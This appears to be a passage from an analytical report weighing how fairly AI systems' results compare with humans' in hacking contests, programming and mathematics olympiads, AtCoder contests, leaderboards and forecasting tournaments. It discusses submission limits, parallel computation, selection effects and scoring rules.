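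Teams in NeuroGrid chose their own track, although Hack The Box calls the contest a "controlled comparison". To enter as an AI team, people had to connect an agent to the contest's system and usually pay for the model, so they were probably more experienced, or at least more determined, than the average human entrant. The top prizes for AI teams, $50,000 in AI credits, may also have attracted people who already had a good agent. The comparison among the top 5% excludes most casual entrants, so it is more informative than the overall comparison, but it covers few AI teams. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, it compared about six AI teams with 48 human teams.

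Some "human-only" teams may also have used AI without declaring it. Organisers of online contests cannot easily check this, and any such help would make the AI teams' lead look smaller than it was. A ban is easier to enforce in person, as at the final of EPFL's LakeCTF contest, where ten teams competed and language models were not allowed (EPFL, 2026).

Sources disagree on whether AI teams were faster than human teams in NeuroGrid. The company's report says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. The report used medians, and an average could show AI teams as slower if a few agents spent many hours repeating themselves without progress. SecurityBrief US reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams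 and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

The fourfold speed advantage at the top could come from parallel work. Hack The Box's note on its method doesn't specify whether the clock starts when the contest opens or when a team opens a challenge. Suppose the clock starts when the contest opens, and every challenge takes either a person or an agent two hours. A team with 36 agents solves everything in two hours. Five people who work separately, one challenge at a time, need eight hours to solve half the challenges. The agents then look four times as fast, although each works at the same speed as a person.

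### Autonomous agents in a student contest

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tested agents that worked without human help. The researchers, from William & Mary and IBM, held a 24-hour contest on campus with 17 challenges written for the event. This made it unlikely that any model had seen the solutions in training. They combined four scaffolds with three Claude models and gave each combination up to three attempts per challenge. The spending limit rose with each attempt, for example from $3 to $5 to $10 with Sonnet 4.5. The combinations solved the following numbers of challenges:

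| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security assistant | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams, and cost about $95. The next two would have placed third and fifth.

In Tang and colleagues' results, the scaffold made as much difference as the model, though they call the model's capability "the dominant bottleneck". Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 challenges depending on the scaffold, and the number solved with the proprietary scaffold varied over the same range depending on the model. The two weaker scaffolds were the ones designed for hacking contests. They restricted the agent to a fixed set of custom tools, while the other two let it install what it needed.

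Second place is a generous summary of the agents' performance, because it is the result of the best of 12 combinations, each with up to three attempts. The human players were mostly undergraduates. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study, and 17 of those had never played in such a contest. The 41 also had a chat assistant with the same Claude models, so the result partly compares autonomous agents with students who could ask an AI for help.

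Tang and colleagues also report that the best agent needed about four hours of running time, a fifth of what the human teams used. They added together its times on the challenges, so running copies in parallel can't explain the difference. But their average times for each type of challenge add up to nearly 15 hours over the whole list. The four-hour total seems to leave out most of the time the agent spent on challenges it never solved.

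In the students' chats, some repeated attempts achieved little. Several of the weaker players pasted in a whole challenge and kept asking for new answers in the same conversation. This succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. Each new answer was based on a conversation that included the earlier failures, so the attempts were far from independent.

### People and agents on the same team

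After the contest, the developers of the proprietary agent worked with it on the five challenges it had failed. Together they solved two, which raised the score to 5,700 points, enough for first place. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to read more of the code, but the agent did the rest of the work.

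This shows that small interventions can get an agent unstuck. But first place is not a fair result for the pair, because the developers already knew which challenges needed their attention and worked on them after the other teams had finished.

Many strong teams now bring agents. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for companies' security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account set aside for an agent, compared with 16 of the next 75, according to the company's report *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Agents may have helped teams reach the top, or strong teams may just be quicker to adopt new tools. Hack The Box says the association doesn't prove a causal effect.

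The agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags and earned 4.6% of the points, and only 46 of the 93 accounts were active. These shares don't measure how much AI was involved, because a player can find a flag with an AI's help and submit it from a personal account.

The median solve came 13.8 hours into the 2026 contest, compared with 26.1 hours in 2024. Agents are one possible reason for the drop, but about four fifths of it had already happened by 2025, when the median was 16.3 hours. The number of teams that solved every challenge instead rose mostly after 2025, from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Hack The Box warns that the challenges, the competitors, their preparation and their tools all changed over these years.

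Some press coverage mixes this contest's results with NeuroGrid's. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* gives the ratios of 3.2 and 1.69 right after the 2026 figures, as if they described the same event. The ratios come from NeuroGrid, as does the widely repeated result that the best human team solved 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Both of Hack The Box's reports agree on this, and Pogorelec also treats the two events separately.

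A mixed team also won the Car Hacking Village contest at the DEF CON 34 conference in August 2026. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a vehicle security company, says its researchers directed several agents at once and solved every challenge within the first 25 hours of the 50-hour contest, ahead of the other teams in a field of 83. The company had come third the year before. Its announcement doesn't show how much the agents added to what the researchers could have done alone.

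### Which challenges remain unsolved

In NeuroGrid, the AI teams' lead was largest on challenges of medium difficulty. They solved the very easy challenges at 2.4 times the human rate, the medium ones at 3.89 times and the hard ones at 2.97 times. A clearer sign of a limit is the three challenges, out of 36, that none of the 120 AI teams solved. The top human team solved all three. According to the developer 0ca, one was of medium difficulty and two were hard, and two of the three involved exploiting flaws in compiled programs. 0ca thinks agents struggle with that kind of challenge partly because debugging tools produce so much text that it fills the model's working memory. If so, better tools might help even without a better model.

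The score of 36 to 32 is weaker evidence because there were eight times as many human teams, so the human side had many more chances to include an exceptional one.

Hack The Box also says that elite AI and human teams were close to parity in coding and reverse engineering, but the ratios it gives, 2.09 and 2.17, would mean that the AI teams still solved about twice as much. Tang and colleagues, however, found that reverse engineering was the only category in which human teams had a higher solve rate than the agents. Cryptography suited the agents best because they could often write a program and run it.

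Claude's other contests in 2025 show how suddenly an agent's progress can stop. In Airbnb's invitation-only contest in June, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. Over the next two days it solved two more and finished 39th of about 180 teams. Its chance of solving the remaining challenges was probably close to zero, so extra time made little difference. Claude did well in picoCTF, a contest for high school students, where it solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th of 10,460 teams. But it solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the qualifier for DEF CON's main contest, two of the hardest events of the year. About 70% of PlaidCTF teams also solved nothing.

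Claude usually struggled with the same challenges as people did. In AI vs. Humans, the one challenge that every AI team failed also had the lowest human solve rate, about 14%. Occasionally, Claude failed for reasons that would hardly trouble a person. In one of two network-defence contests, a server showed everyone who connected an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation filled Claude's working memory, and Claude lost track of its attempt to log in. It placed 10th of 28 and sixth of nine in the two contests.

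CAI came closer to the top human teams at a contest on industrial systems in October 2025, according to its developers. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, report that CAI briefly led more than 1,000 teams after seven hours. It had solved 32 of 34 challenges by hour 24, when the developers stopped it, and it finished sixth. The top three teams each solved 33, including a 1,000-point challenge that no other team solved.

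CAI had as many points after 24 hours as the eventual winner, before deductions for hints. Nobody knows whether it would have solved its missing challenge with a second day. People fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its flags and occasionally guided it, and the team used every official hint.

Newer models solve more of the challenges, at least the older ones. On the Cybench challenges, 0ca notes the best Claude models went from 20% to 86% in ten months of 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since passed 90%. Models may have seen solutions to some of these challenges in training, so results from new contests are more convincing. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* says the gap to strong human teams narrowed during 2025, but it cites research led by Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops CAI. The 15 perfect scores in the 2026 benchmark and the 16 at BSidesSF suggest ordinary contests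 are becoming too easy to separate the best teams, most of which probably use AI.

The best human teams still outperform AI agents at elite contests. In April 2026, Include Security wrote that AI couldn't solve most of the challenges at contests such as hxp and DEF CON on its own. In July, an autonomous agent built by the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and the Codegate Security Forum took part in the final of Codegate, a leading international contest in Seoul. *Mind against machine* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes the agent as a special guest, so it may not have had to qualify. It finished 18th in the general division, according to the Korean news site Newsway (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). A Japanese team, BunkyoWesterns, won.

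## Programming, mathematics and machine-learning contests

Most programming contests limit or penalise wrong answers, so the rules on submissions affect what a high score means. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, each student works alone on six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, and students keep their best result on each one over as many as 50 submissions per problem. Few students have time to write 50 different programs for one problem, so the limit hardly affects them, but it matters much more to an AI system that can write thousands.

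### The same model with 50 and with 10,000 submissions

At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the system had the same ten hours and submission limit as the students. It scored 213 out of 600, placing in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. A newer model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems within the original limit.

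| System | Candidate programs per problem | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice of candidates | 10,000 | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with its selection method | 10,000 | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, with a simple selection rule | about 1,000 | 50 | 395.64 |

(The paper gives o1-ioi's 10,000 candidates as a number per problem in one place and per subtask in another, so the true total may be several times larger.)

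o1-ioi was allowed only 50 submissions, so it had to select the programs most likely to be correct. For each subtask, the scaffold generated 256 random test inputs, ran the programs on them, and grouped those with identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, and submitted the best programs in turn. This method scored 57 points more than choosing programs at random would have.

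The same model scored both 213 and 362. Programs worth about 362 points were presumably already among the candidates, but the system couldn't identify all of them. With 10,000 submissions it didn't need to, because the olympiad's judge tested every program and counted the best results. The extra 149 points therefore came from information that no student gets. The selection method gained only 57 of the 206 points that perfect selection would have added over random choice.

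The o3 result is different because the judge gave that model no more help than a student could get. o3 also chose its 50 submissions from about a tenth as many candidate programs, by the crude rule of taking those on which it had used the most computation. More submissions or more candidates therefore can't explain its higher score, so o3 must have written better programs.

But the result doesn't show that o3 was more capable when given the same amount of computation. The paper doesn't compare the total computation used in the two runs, and each o3 candidate may have needed much more than each o1-ioi candidate. o3 often wrote a slow but simple solution to check its faster one, while o1-ioi's scaffold had done part of this checking outside the model. OpenAI also ran o3 after the olympiad, with more recent training data, although it says that the data predated the contest and that a search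 found none of the contest problems in the data.

OpenAI's next live entry did much better, ranking sixth against 330 students at the 2025 olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

### Outscoring every student in 2026

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports that a system from the chip maker NVIDIA scored 535.4 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the gold-medal threshold was 361.12. The best student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (Global Times, 2026) also reports.

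The system kept to the students' time limits, worked without internet access and made no more than 50 submissions per problem. The olympiad's organizers didn't supervise the run or include it in the ranking, so the score is self-reported. The researchers ran the system before the problems became public, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the solutions.

For each problem, the system wrote 200 programs, picked ten that differed from one another, and submitted them. The judge returned a score for every subtask, and the system used these scores and some of the earlier programs to write the next 200. After four rounds, it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted the ten that did best on its own tests. In total, it wrote 1,800 programs per problem, using up to 760 NVIDIA processors at once.

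Before the contest, Ficek and colleagues traded some capability for scale by compressing the model. On the 2025 olympiad, compression lowered its average score with one program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8%. But the compressed model produced text 3.7 times as fast, so it could write far more programs before time ran out.

Repeated rounds contributed a large part of such scores. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds. The gold-medal cutoff was 438.3. The number of rounds also changed which of NVIDIA's models looked better. After one round, a much smaller model led the large one by 361 points to 344. The large model made better use of the judge's feedback, though, and led by 502 to 468 after five rounds.

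Luck also played a part. After the contest, the researchers ran their standard version five times on the 2026 problems, and it scored between 495.0 and 545.8. At least one of those runs would have finished behind Xu. But the average, 521.72, was well above Xu's score, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the lead over the students.

Ficek and colleagues say that their result is not an equal-resource comparison. It shows what a model can do in ten hours with a large cluster of processors and 50 verdicts per problem. The single-program scores better indicate the model's skill on each attempt.

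### The collegiate finals

At the World Finals of the ICPC, the collegiate programming contest, each team of three students shares one computer for five hours. The 20-minute penalties make guessing hurt a competitor's result more than at the olympiad. Guessing also teaches the competitor less, because the judge reports only whether a program is right. Ficek and colleagues found that extra rounds stopped helping sooner on collegiate problems than on olympiad problems, and they attribute this to the sparser feedback.

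OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems at the 2025 finals, while the best university team, from St Petersburg, solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports the company's account that its system had the usual five hours and the same problem files as the students, and that an official judge checked its programs in parallel with theirs. Willison (2025) adds that the system could run code but had no internet access.

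Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that this would have earned second place. Gemini competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the university teams. Both AI systems solved problem C, which no university team solved.

The judging and the time limit make these results stronger evidence than a company's test on old problems. But the placings are hypothetical, and the AI systems were not limited to one shared computer, as the human teams were. OpenAI used several models, with GPT-5 solving 11 problems and an experimental model solving the twelfth on its ninth submission. The eight rejected submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes, but OpenAI would still have come first because nobody else solved all 12 problems.

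*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) claims a gold-medal placing for another NVIDIA model on the same 2025 problems, under looser conditions. The model solved 10 of the 12, eight of them within 100 submissions. In the real contest, solving a problem on the hundredth attempt would add 33 hours of penalties to the team's time. The result shows that the model could eventually write correct programs for 10 problems, but a team that needed so many attempts would lose almost any tiebreak.

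Informal tests can distort speed in a similar way. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a test held five days after a contest on Codeforces, a programming site, using one problem from that contest. Of 519 competitors, only the winner had solved it, almost 110 minutes into the two-hour contest. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5.

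But the competitors had seven problems to solve, while the models had one. The winner finished an easier version of the problem at minute 70 and then spent about 40 minutes on the hard one, so the models were roughly three times as fast, not eight. The testers also checked the programs on their own computers instead of sending them to the site's judge. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to run a script to test its idea, but the testers had switched off its tools, and it returned no program.

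### Who marks the proofs

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs, which people mark, so an AI system's score depends on who marks it. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs. Willison notes that both systems worked without tools.

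In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed that their models had achieved full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to البلاد's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026). A perfect score depends especially on strict marking, because a lenient marker might miss the one gap in a proof that would rule it out. Automated marking adds another source of error. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, reports scores that another language model gave to a set of olympiad-style proofs.

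### Optimisation contests on AtCoder

The Japanese site AtCoder runs "heuristic" contests, in which competitors look for good solutions to problems too hard to solve perfectly, such as planning a factory's production. Competitors can keep improving a program until time runs out, which suits an agent that can try thousands of variations.

A person still narrowly beat an OpenAI model over ten hours in the heuristic division of the 2025 World Tour Finals. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, finished about 9.5% ahead, by the scores in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). The model beat the other human finalists, who numbered ten according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). It ran on its own, under the same rules as the people, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.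 OpenAI, which sponsored the event, didn't say which model it had used.

The Japanese company Sakana AI has disclosed more about its ALE-Agent, which won a regular four-hour AtCoder contest in December 2025 against 804 people. The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 calls a minute. The run cost about $1,300. Some of the calls analysed earlier results, so the number of calls is not the number of programs it wrote.

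The win seems to have depended on both scale and capability. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it. After reading the logs, he credited the agent's combination of reasoning and a huge number of trials, as well as a clever search method he had not anticipated. He still thought people had done better on the part that needed insight from experiments. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, said the agent had usually used expected methods and implemented them very well, which tended to work best in short contests. Sakana AI says it doesn't yet know which parts of the agent's design mattered most.

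In 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the World Tour Finals. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a two-day heuristic problem meant to favour people. OpenAI still scored about seven times as much as the best human, according to 안's article for the Korean broadcaster SBS, *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁*. Points on such a problem need not rise in proportion to the quality of the solution, so the score doesn't mean the system is seven times as skilled. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system.

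The algorithm division gives clearer evidence of capability, since its problems have exact answers. OpenAI's system solved all five in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. None of the 12 human finalists solved problems C or E. Speed alone can't explain this lead. One finalist solved the easiest problem before the AI did. The system also took about three hours to solve problem D and nearly six to solve problem E, on which it made five wrong attempts.

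After two hours, the system had already solved three problems and no person had solved more than one, so the length of the contest didn't decide the winner either. A shorter contest would only have failed to show that the system could make progress on a problem after hours of failure. Scale may still have helped. An OpenAI researcher described the entry as a model with a small scaffold for using more computing power during the contest.

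### The best of many entries

ALE-Agent entered many contests besides the one it won in December. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that it came 21st out of more than 1,000 in a May 2025 contest, and CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) gives its places before the win as 8th to 53rd. The agent used newer models by December, so it had probably improved. But a competitor that enters often will also have some unusually good results, and the best one gets the news coverage.

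Across all its contests, the agent's performance corresponded to a rating of 2,592, or 66th among active AtCoder users. The rating is a better guide to its usual level than the win, though it may lag behind recent improvement. CNews explains that a bad result in these contests doesn't lower the rating, so it also somewhat favours frequent entrants.

Selection can have a large effect even when all the entries are equally good. Suppose 100 models each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and a leaderboard tests each on its own random sample of 1,600 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the 100 scores would average about 82.5%, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the models' true accuracy.

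| Equally good entries | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The first few extra entries help the most. Going from one entry to ten adds 1.5 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.7.

The calculation assumes normally distributed, independent errors. On most leaderboards, all entries answer the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises every score and gives no entry an advantage. If the correlation between entries' errors is ρ, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 would lead by about 1.25 points instead of 2.5.

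Testing the chosen entry on fresh questions removes the advantage, so in the example its expected score would fall back to 80%. Many machine-learning contests use a hidden final test in this way, but the advantage returns if the organisers count each competitor's best result on the hidden data, as in the DrivenData contest.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), accused Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, of allowing this kind of selection. Visitors to the site compare the answers of two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could privately test several variants of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still, on average, be about two standard deviations above their mean.

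The leaderboard's organisers replied that any company may submit more models for testing, so it isn't unfair if one company tests more than the others. They also objected that the paper's simulation assumed all variants were equally good. Real variants differ, and a company that picks the one people like most may really have found a better model.

The winning variant may be both better than the other 26 and lucky. Only new votes, collected after the company has made its choice, can show how much of its lead remains. The organisers' point about equal access is weaker, because a company with the money to train 27 variants has more chances than one that can afford only two. Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome.

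### Placing an agent on a finished leaderboard

Researchers often give an agent the problem from an old contest and work out where the agent would have ranked. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *MLE-bench* (2024) with 75 contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Their best agent, which used the o1-preview model, reached at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests with one attempt at each. The share rose to 34.1% when the agent had eight attempts at each contest and only the best counted.

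A live competitor would have to choose among the eight without knowing how they did on the hidden data. The meaning of a medal also varies, because Kaggle gives at least a bronze to the top 40% of teams in small contests but only to the top 10% in the largest.

*ALE-Bench* (2025) applies the same idea to past AtCoder contests. Agents submit programs, receive feedback and try again within a fixed time, and the benchmark converts their scores into a performance value similar to a chess rating. It covers 40 problems, according to Epoch AI, so one lucky contest matters much less than in a news report about a single win. Researchers can also repeat the test with different time limits or numbers of attempts, which a live event rarely allows.

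A place on a finished contest's leaderboard is weaker evidence than the same place in a live contest. Winners often publish their methods, and a model may have learned them in training. *MLE-bench* also uses its own test sets for many contests, because Kaggle keeps the original answers secret, so the agents and the people were not always tested on the same data. The human scores are also fixed, so an agent from 2026 may be compared with people who used 2018 software and could do much better today.

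People in a live contest can also respond to the agent. At the 2025 AtCoder finals, OpenAI's model led for most of the ten hours before Dębiak overtook it near the end. If OpenAI had run the model a week later and compared its result with the final scores, Dębiak could not have seen the model's score and tried to beat it.

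## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, two entrants who both give an event a 70% chance earn the same score while those forecasts stand, even if one reached that answer first. In bug hunting, the second entrant to find a bug often earns nothing. An agent also can't make fifty guesses and count only the best one, because each entrant has only one forecast on a question at a time.

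Scale and speed still help in other ways. An agent can answer every question, start as soon as each one opens, and revise its forecasts day and night. It can also use more computation on each forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus' research, reports a survey in which prize-winning bots made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others.

### From one forecast to a season's total

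Metaculus bases its peer score on the probability that each forecaster gave to the outcome that actually happened:

peer score = 100 × (ln of own probability − average ln of the others' probabilities)

Suppose three people forecast whether an event will happen:

| Forecast for "yes" | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +49 | −90 |
| 60% | +6 | +14 |
| 40% | −55 | +75 |

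The scores on each question add up to zero, apart from rounding, so a positive score means that a forecaster did better than the others, whether the question was easy or hard.

Metaculus then averages the score over the question's planned lifetime. If the event happens and the other forecasts stay the same, the 80% forecaster gets 49 points for joining at the start and about 25 for joining halfway through.

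Slow updating also lowers a forecaster's score. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, and news on day 10 raises the correct probability from 50% to 90%. A forecaster who takes five days to update will score, on average, about six points lower than an otherwise identical one who updates at once.

Metaculus adds up each forecaster's scores across the tournament, counting unanswered questions as zero and giving less weight to closely related ones. A person who averages 20 points on 20 questions therefore has 400, while an agent that averages 8 on 60 questions has 480 and ranks higher. Metaculus divides any prize money in proportion to the square of the total, so the agent's 20% lead would earn it 44% more.

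However, answering more questions helps only forecasters who are better than their rivals. If the agent averaged −2 points per question, it would lose 120 points by answering 60 questions. Unlike a weak bug-hunting agent, which can build up a large total by searching more sites, a weak forecaster only falls further behind.

Metaculus ranks entrants by total score because a high average on a few questions may be luck. In its spring 2026 bot tournament, FutureSearch's bot had one of the five best average scores but came 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 scored questions. The developer of another bot estimated that it had lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

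### AI entries in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that both people and bots can enter. The table shows the best AI result in each season beside the results of a much simpler bot that Metaculus ran. The last column ranks the simpler bot only among entrants who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

| Season | Best AI result | Metaculus' bot, all entrants | Metaculus' bot, high-coverage entrants |
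|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Top ten (Mantic) | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 4th (Mantic) | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 3rd (Preseen) | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |
| Summer 2026 | 1st (Jeffrey Liang) | – | – |

In spring 2026, Metaculus' bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those who had answered most of the questions. Its rank was the same in both groups, so everyone who beat it had answered most of the questions. Those people may also have been more skilled or committed than the rest, so the number of questions answered probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

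The same correction applies to the leading agents. Mantic, a British startup, placed fourth in fall 2025 and advertises this as the top 1% of 539 human forecasters. All the entrants near the top had high coverage, so it is fairer to say that Mantic placed fourth among about 42 serious competitors. That is still a strong result, and Mantic says it finished ahead of six professional forecasters. The company credits AI with letting it scale "across forecasting breadth, depth, and speed".

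In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won on 5 September, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI entries took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars for data and computing power. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

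According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, while the season was still under way. The article doesn't give the winning margin or the number of questions each entrant answered. Without that number and each entrant's average score, nobody can tell how much of the AI entries' success came from better forecasts.

A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future that he thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. He says a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. This speed can make a forecast more accurate as well as earlier. A person with a week to spend on every question might do as well, but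 few people in a Cup with fifty questions have that much time.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, reward speed more directly, because a badly priced bet disappears once somebody takes it. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten attributes such profits partly to volume, since an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week while a person may need several hours to find and analyse one. The developer didn't expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already made the easiest profits. His return was the sixth best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical forecasting agent would earn.

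### Bots and professionals on the same questions

Metaculus also compares bots with its "Pros", forecasters whom it selects for their excellent records. The design removes most of the advantage of coverage and frequent updating. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how it worked in early 2026:

1. Metaculus gave the bots 297 questions that it later scored, and ten Pros answered a random third of them, 99 in all.
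2. It chose the ten bots with the highest totals on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.
3. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored only the forecast that stood when the question closed.

The head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), using the probabilities they gave to the outcome that happened. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and an average of −1.25 means about 1% lower.

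*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest figure and its p-value. The interval in the last row is an approximation based on that p-value.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
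| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Better coverage can't explain the improvement, because both teams answered the same questions. The further change by summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Matching the questions therefore changes the verdict on 2025 more than the verdict on 2026. Mantic's agent reached the top ten of the Cup in summer 2025, but in the quarter when that Cup opened, a team of the best bots lost to the Pros by 20 points per question. For 2026, first and second place in the Cup suggest that AI has overtaken people, while the matched results show no clear difference between the best bots and the Pros. They don't prove equality, since the summer interval allows for a lead of about six points on either side. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*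 claims that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", but the matched results, while consistent with "equal", don't support "beat".

In spring 2026, the Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. The bots' result is therefore impressive for the time they had, but it doesn't show how well either side could forecast with the other's time limit.

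The bots had an advantage on some numerical questions because they could submit detailed probability distributions through software, while people had to draw theirs on a screen. When the answer had to be a whole number, some developers put all of their bot's probability on whole numbers, which raised its score without any better knowledge of the answer. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it noticed. The bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numerical questions that spring and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, although these smaller samples are even noisier.

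Adding more bots to the team improved its score only up to a point. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Averaging forecasts cancels out some errors, but eventually the bots added are so much weaker that they make the combined forecast worse.

Metaculus also ranked bots and Pros individually on the shared questions. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four did so in summer. This ranking also depends on how many questions each forecaster answered, because it adds up points. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's two bots, came 15th in spring after answering 71 of the 99 questions. Its average of 23.2 points was higher than the averages of six of the ten Pros, though it might have done worse on the 28 questions it didn't answer.

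ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the Metaculus comparison, where both sides forecast the same events at about the same time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

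### How much luck a season contains

In spring 2026, the difference between the bots' and the Pros' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, judging by the width of the confidence interval. If the difference between two equally good Cup entrants' scores varied that much on each of 50 independent questions, the gap between their totals would have a standard deviation of about 130 points, and they would finish at least 100 points apart more than 40% of the time.

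The calculation is rough because two individuals probably differ more than two teams, while averaging over a question's lifetime may reduce the differences.

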